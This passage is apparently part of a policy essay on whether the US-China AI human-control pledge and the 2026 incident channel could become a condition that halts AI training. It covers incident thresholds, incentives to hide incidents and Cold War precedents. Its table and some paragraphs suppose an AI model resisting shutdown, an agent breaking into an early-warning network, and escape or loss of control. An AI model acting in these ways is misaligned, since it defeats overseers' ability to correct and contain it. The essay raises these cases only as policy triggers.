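The pledge, rewritten as a condition on training, might read, "When either party reports a serious AI incident through the bilateral channel, the developer responsible shall stop training the model concerned until both parties agree that the danger has passed."

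A halt trigger has four parts, the first of which is something to measure. The US-China incident channel provides only some of that first part, because the White House fact sheet did not define "incident". American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

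Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Hugging Face incident would meet that test. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The September contact with a chatbot probably would not qualify under Chan's threshold, and an agent that entered an early-warning network and only read the data might not either, since it would have damaged nothing. Sisson's view covers the early-warning case better because she looks at where an incident happens. She said the leaders of both countries should hear quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure.

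Triolo added that before any of these thresholds could work, each government would need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. For the illustrative clause, it would also need the power to stop a company's training run. That power would be the actual condition on training, and a government could create it without an agreement with its rival.

Attaching a halt to the channel could also stop governments from using it. Suppose that reporting an incident does a government 1 unit of harm through embarrassment, and that hiding one does 20 units if the truth comes out, which happens 30% of the time. Hiding then has an expected harm of 6, so the government reports. If a report also triggers a halt that does 10 units of harm, the harm from reporting rises to 11. The expected harm from hiding is only 9, even if discovery also triggers the halt, so the government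 stays quiet. These figures are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them. The channel exists so that one side can tell the other that a strange event was an accident, and with a halt attached, governments would have the strongest reason to hide the incidents where this matters most.

Letting the victim's report trigger the halt would solve that problem, but each government could then interrupt its rival's best training run by making an accusation. Some joint investigation would have to come first, and it might be slow. The scholar Carla Freeman, cited in The Straits Times, doubts the value of the existing military crisis line because Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days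 or longer.

A short automatic pause would be easier to accept. As soon as the developer or its government confirmed an intrusion, the developer would stop only the training run in question, for perhaps three days. Governments would use the channel to report the intrusion, not to decide whether to pause. A three-day halt would set the developer back so little that a government might still report honestly, but for the same reason it would do little to slow the development of more capable models.

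The US government would probably resist even this. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said after the September summit that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Requiring an American company to stop work because of a message from Beijing would be a good example of that drift.

The launch recommendation is the case closest to what Biden and Xi discussed in Lima, but none of the clauses would stop a training run because of it. The clauses that cover training are triggered by a loss of control, an ability to attack or an escape, any of which could arise while humans kept complete authority over nuclear weapons.

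| Illustrative clause | Model recommends a launch | Office model resists shutdown | Agent enters an early-warning network | Effect on other training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable systems only | Nothing, if officers can correct it and switch it off | Stops the run | Stops the run, unless people sent the agent | Anything from none to a near-total halt, depending on the proof required |
| Certificate for nuclear-related systems | Stops the connection, not the training | Nothing, unless a nuclear command wants the model | Nothing | None |
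| No ability to breach nuclear networks | Nothing | Nothing, unless it also has that ability | Stops the run, if getting in took real skill | A limit on cyber ability, measured by a proxy |
| No intrusions during training | Nothing | Nothing, if it stays inside the test environment | Stops the run until the developer repairs containment | Better containment, with no limit on ability |
| Incident report as trigger | Nothing | Nothing | Stops the run, if a government reports it | None until a report arrives |

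## Whether the pledge makes a halt easier to negotiate

The human-control pledge might help governments negotiate a limit on training, even though redrafting cannot turn the pledge itself into one. Officials who negotiated it know their counterparts, and a government that has kept a small promise may be taken more seriously when it proposes a larger one. Several people have argued for building on the Lima pledge in roughly this way, although none of them had a halt to training in mind.

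### The case for building on Lima

Jake Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser when Biden and Xi met in Lima. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the pledge may look like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", since hardly anyone wants AI to control nuclear weapons. But the pledge took more than a year to negotiate. Beijing is wary of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to differ visibly with Moscow. Sullivan concludes that the United States and China can manage a danger together while competing hard, and he wants senior officials to follow up with regular talks.

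The year of negotiation may also be a discouraging sign. If a promise that changed almost nothing took that long, a halt to training could take far longer, and Sullivan notes that nuclear arms control took years to devise and decades to maintain. He adds that nuclear negotiators basically knew what a warhead could do, whereas experts disagree about whether AI will spread slowly, like an ordinary technology, or lead to superintelligence within a few years. Two governments on opposite sides of that argument would also disagree about how dangerous further training is. Sullivan doesn't propose a halt, and he writes that in office he worked hard to keep the American lead.

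Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would extend the pledge to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and bring it into the United Nations, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He would also add detailed, operational rules for assessing and controlling risk.

Britain and France already made a similar promise in 2022, so Russia would be the main addition. Vladimir Putin showed faint interest when he said in Shenzhen that all three leaders broadly agreed on the need to pay attention to some uses of AI to prevent security threats, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, which cites the New York Times. Widening the pledge would bring in the states that could start a nuclear war, but a halt to training would need different members, because some of those states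 could do little to enforce it. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads but no AI developer near the frontier, while the companies that dominate the supply of advanced chips and chipmaking machines are in Taiwan and the Netherlands, which have no nuclear weapons of their own.

Deepening the pledge looks more useful. Officers and engineers from both countries would have to agree on exact rules for AI systems and on what counts as evidence that a system follows them. Negotiators of a halt would also have to do this work. The rules would still concern nuclear command, though.

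Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave similar advice before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), they recommend moving the discussion of AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could settle what the pledge means in practice. They would also extend the talks to conventional forces, to cover, for example, what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target or if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's.

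Stokes and Remler expect two objections. The first is that talks encourage concessions to Beijing. They reply that diplomats can also use talks to deliver firm warnings. The second is that any agreement would constrain the United States more than China, which has a poor record of keeping promises such as the 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. They accept that this record calls for vigilance, but argue that Washington already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without giving up American capabilities.

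That reply works for the talks they propose but not for a halt, which would restrict American capabilities by design. They also call military AI the "most tractable issue" because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation, while their companies compete fiercely for customers. This is a good reason to begin with military AI, but it also means that success there would be little evidence that the two governments could agree to restrain those companies.

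### Hotlines and warships

War on the Rocks argues that the September dialogue and incident channel are best understood as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their forces or technology. Rivals adopted many such measures during the Cold War, and some lasted.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep Moscow from misjudging American moves. In 1987 the two governments added permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Barack Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. Over half a century, these channels came to cover new subjects but remained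 a way of sending messages.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules to stop US and Soviet warships and aircraft from harassing one another, but it did not limit how many ships either country could build. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and not to simulate attacks, and the two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

Both measures were soon followed by treaties that did impose limits. The two superpowers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two months after the hotline agreement, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty one day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement. But negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958 and on missile limits since 1969, so the confidence-building measures did not start either negotiation. They probably came from the same improvement in relations as the treaties, and may have helped to sustain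 it. Washington and Beijing are not negotiating about training, so there are no talks that better relations could help to finish.

Trump, Xi and Putin endorsed a sentence about nuclear war in Shenzhen, and its history gives further reason for caution. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on it in 1985, and two years later they signed a major treaty to abolish a whole class of missiles. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) recounts that five nuclear powers repeated the sentence in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, after which Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow. Agreement on such a principle therefore seems to be a poor guide to what the parties will do next.

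### What a kept promise proves

Keeping the pledge could still build trust, which a halt badly needs. In the training game with k = 6, a state halts only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will halt too. Suppose it starts out 50% sure. Suppose also that a rival who would honour a halt has a 99% chance of keeping the human-control pledge, and that a rival who would cheat on a halt has a 95% chance, because the pledge costs so little to keep. These figures are invented. After seeing the pledge kept, the state should put the probability that its rival would honour a halt at

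(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

Its confidence has barely moved, and even this assumes that it can see whether the rival is keeping the pledge, which it can't.

A more demanding promise would be better evidence of trustworthiness. For example, each government might let the other's experts examine a new model before release. If a trustworthy rival would do so 90% of the time and an untrustworthy one 30%, one such step would raise the state's confidence in its rival from 50% to 75%, and a second, independent step would raise it to 90%. A series of small agreements can therefore lead to a halt, provided that the later ones require something an untrustworthy government would rather not give. The agreements between Lima and Shenzhen required nothing of that kind.

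### Taiwan and the limits of the relationship

China and the United States last held nuclear arms control talks in November 2023. China declined to continue, and in July 2024 it announced that it had suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two countries made the Lima pledge four months after that announcement.

The two governments agreed on a nuclear risk while their nuclear talks were frozen, which may support Sullivan's view, but the agreement did not restart the talks. The pledge was also unusually safe from such disputes because it required no meetings, inspectors or data, so Beijing had nothing to suspend. A halt to training would require all three for as long as it lasted. If China barred American inspectors whenever Washington sold weapons to Taiwan, American companies would soon demand permission to train again.

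The Shenzhen summit brought some movement on nuclear arms control. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control. But the three presidents' declaration set out no steps for managing nuclear risks or limiting arsenals. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese would ask the United States to cut 2,000 weapons in exchange for stopping their own build-up, and that this was "a hard thing" for him. If the leaders cannot easily negotiate limits on weapons their governments have counted for decades, they are unlikely to find it easier to negotiate limits on AI training runs.

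Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He told a panel, VOA reports, that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees some value in talks, which could help each government understand the risks. Two months later, Trump and Xi reportedly went a little further by agreeing on human involvement in major military actions. This is weak evidence that McGuire set the limit too low, because the understanding is unwritten and neither government has explained it.

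Kyle Chan of Brookings told Agence France-Presse before the Shenzhen meeting that Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times). If Chan and McGuire are both right, a government that feels secure in its lead can most easily agree to talks but also has the most to lose, at least in relative terms, from a halt.

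### An easy agreement in place of a hard one

A modest agreement can also make a stronger one less likely. Leaders have little time together and want something to announce, and once they have it, public pressure may fade. The usual example is the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which removed most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed voters, but testing continued underground.

War on the Rocks describes a related danger, that officials come to treat negotiating confidence-building measures as an end in itself and lose sight of the military benefits they sought. Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reports that in the same interview he said of AI development that "there's no turning back on this".

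The pledge could have displaced a halt only if a halt had been achievable. Nothing in the public record suggests that Biden, Trump or Xi ever considered one and settled for human control instead, so the pledge has probably displaced very little so far. The risk that it displaces a halt would grow if voters or legislators began to demand limits on training, because either government could then cite the pledge as proof that it was already dealing with the matter.

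### The dialogue from Geneva to Shenzhen

According to the article that reports Sun's proposal, the first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, led to the Lima pledge. Sullivan writes that they produced no significant results, though the two sides did identify areas that needed more work. Both accounts agree that the talks were a start, but the two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks for about two years.

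The Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the channel being run by generalists instead of institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. The paper's central argument is that, in both countries, different people hold the authority and the knowledge of how to test advanced models, so an endorsement by the leaders produces "a channel, not a process".

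When talks resumed in September 2026, the two governments ran them through their trade negotiators, with Bessent leading the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. This arrangement gave the talks access to both presidents, but the US Treasury has little experience with AI, and Bessent's staff is small. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. That made an agreement on incidents easier, but most plans for verifying a halt begin with chips.

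Over two years, the governments added a dialogue, an incident channel and a reported understanding about major military actions, none of which covered training. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected came closest, but it was still a plan when he spoke on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

It is uncertain whether officials carried out that plan. The two sides had set the next round for 27 November and discussed its agenda and participants several times, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published an account of the meeting. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before releasing a system, which suggests he considered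 that question unsettled.

Talks about testing could do more to bring about a halt than the human-control pledge has. A halt trigger needs a measure and a threshold, and experts who compare methods might agree on both. They might also bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer, and the governments cannot agree to a halt while one is much less afraid than the other. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, favours this kind of narrow cooperation. She considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation and exercises in which both sides work through the same scenario.

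The American rules would make such an exchange awkward. A June 2026 executive order set up a secret test of models' cyber abilities and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Participation is voluntary. The test's threshold is classified because it could reveal what the government knows about cyber operations, so American officials could hardly share it with Beijing. Any list of best practices would therefore omit the threshold, which is the part of the method most useful for a halt trigger.

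The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the agency with the most experience testing models, cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Asia Society expects the two countries to need at least one to two years to build technical and political channels, which would first cover cyberattacks and biological weapons. They would discuss loss of control and self-improving AI, the dangers most relevant to training, only in Asia Society's most optimistic scenario.

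### Calls to slow down

Other people have asked for slower development without relying on the pledge. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter, did so in July 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate internationally. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, published an essay warning that humanity could hardly stay in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, VOA reports. Wang did not ask for a halt, but Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted his essay and called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban superintelligence.

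The Trump administration has rejected the idea of a halt. Trump has said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, and in Shenzhen he called it "almost completely good", but added that "we have to watch it". He was more accommodating when he talked about China, telling NBC on 19 November that he and Xi both favoured some limits, at least minimal ones, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He also told Fox News that the two countries would work out sensible rules together, as UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reports. These remarks are consistent if the limits apply to the use of AI and not its development. Accepting human control over military decisions has not visibly made his administration more open to slowing development.

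Beijing does not appear to have answered the letter or Amodei's essay directly. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off" and compete to be safer. Taken literally, that would be a condition on starting, which is closer to a condition on training than anything American officials have said. But Xie did not mention any limit on how fast development could go after the check.

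Asked on 28 September whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China wanted to continue the dialogue and that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Washington rejects global regulation, so the two governments disagree even about where they would negotiate a halt.

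Chinese scholars who favour cooperation have set their own conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods, and setting red lines for AI in nuclear command. But she writes that China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US", and that safety should not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI or open-source models. A ceiling on training, whatever its purpose, would restrict civilian AI. To win over someone with Cai's views, it would at least need thresholds that Chinese experts had helped to write.
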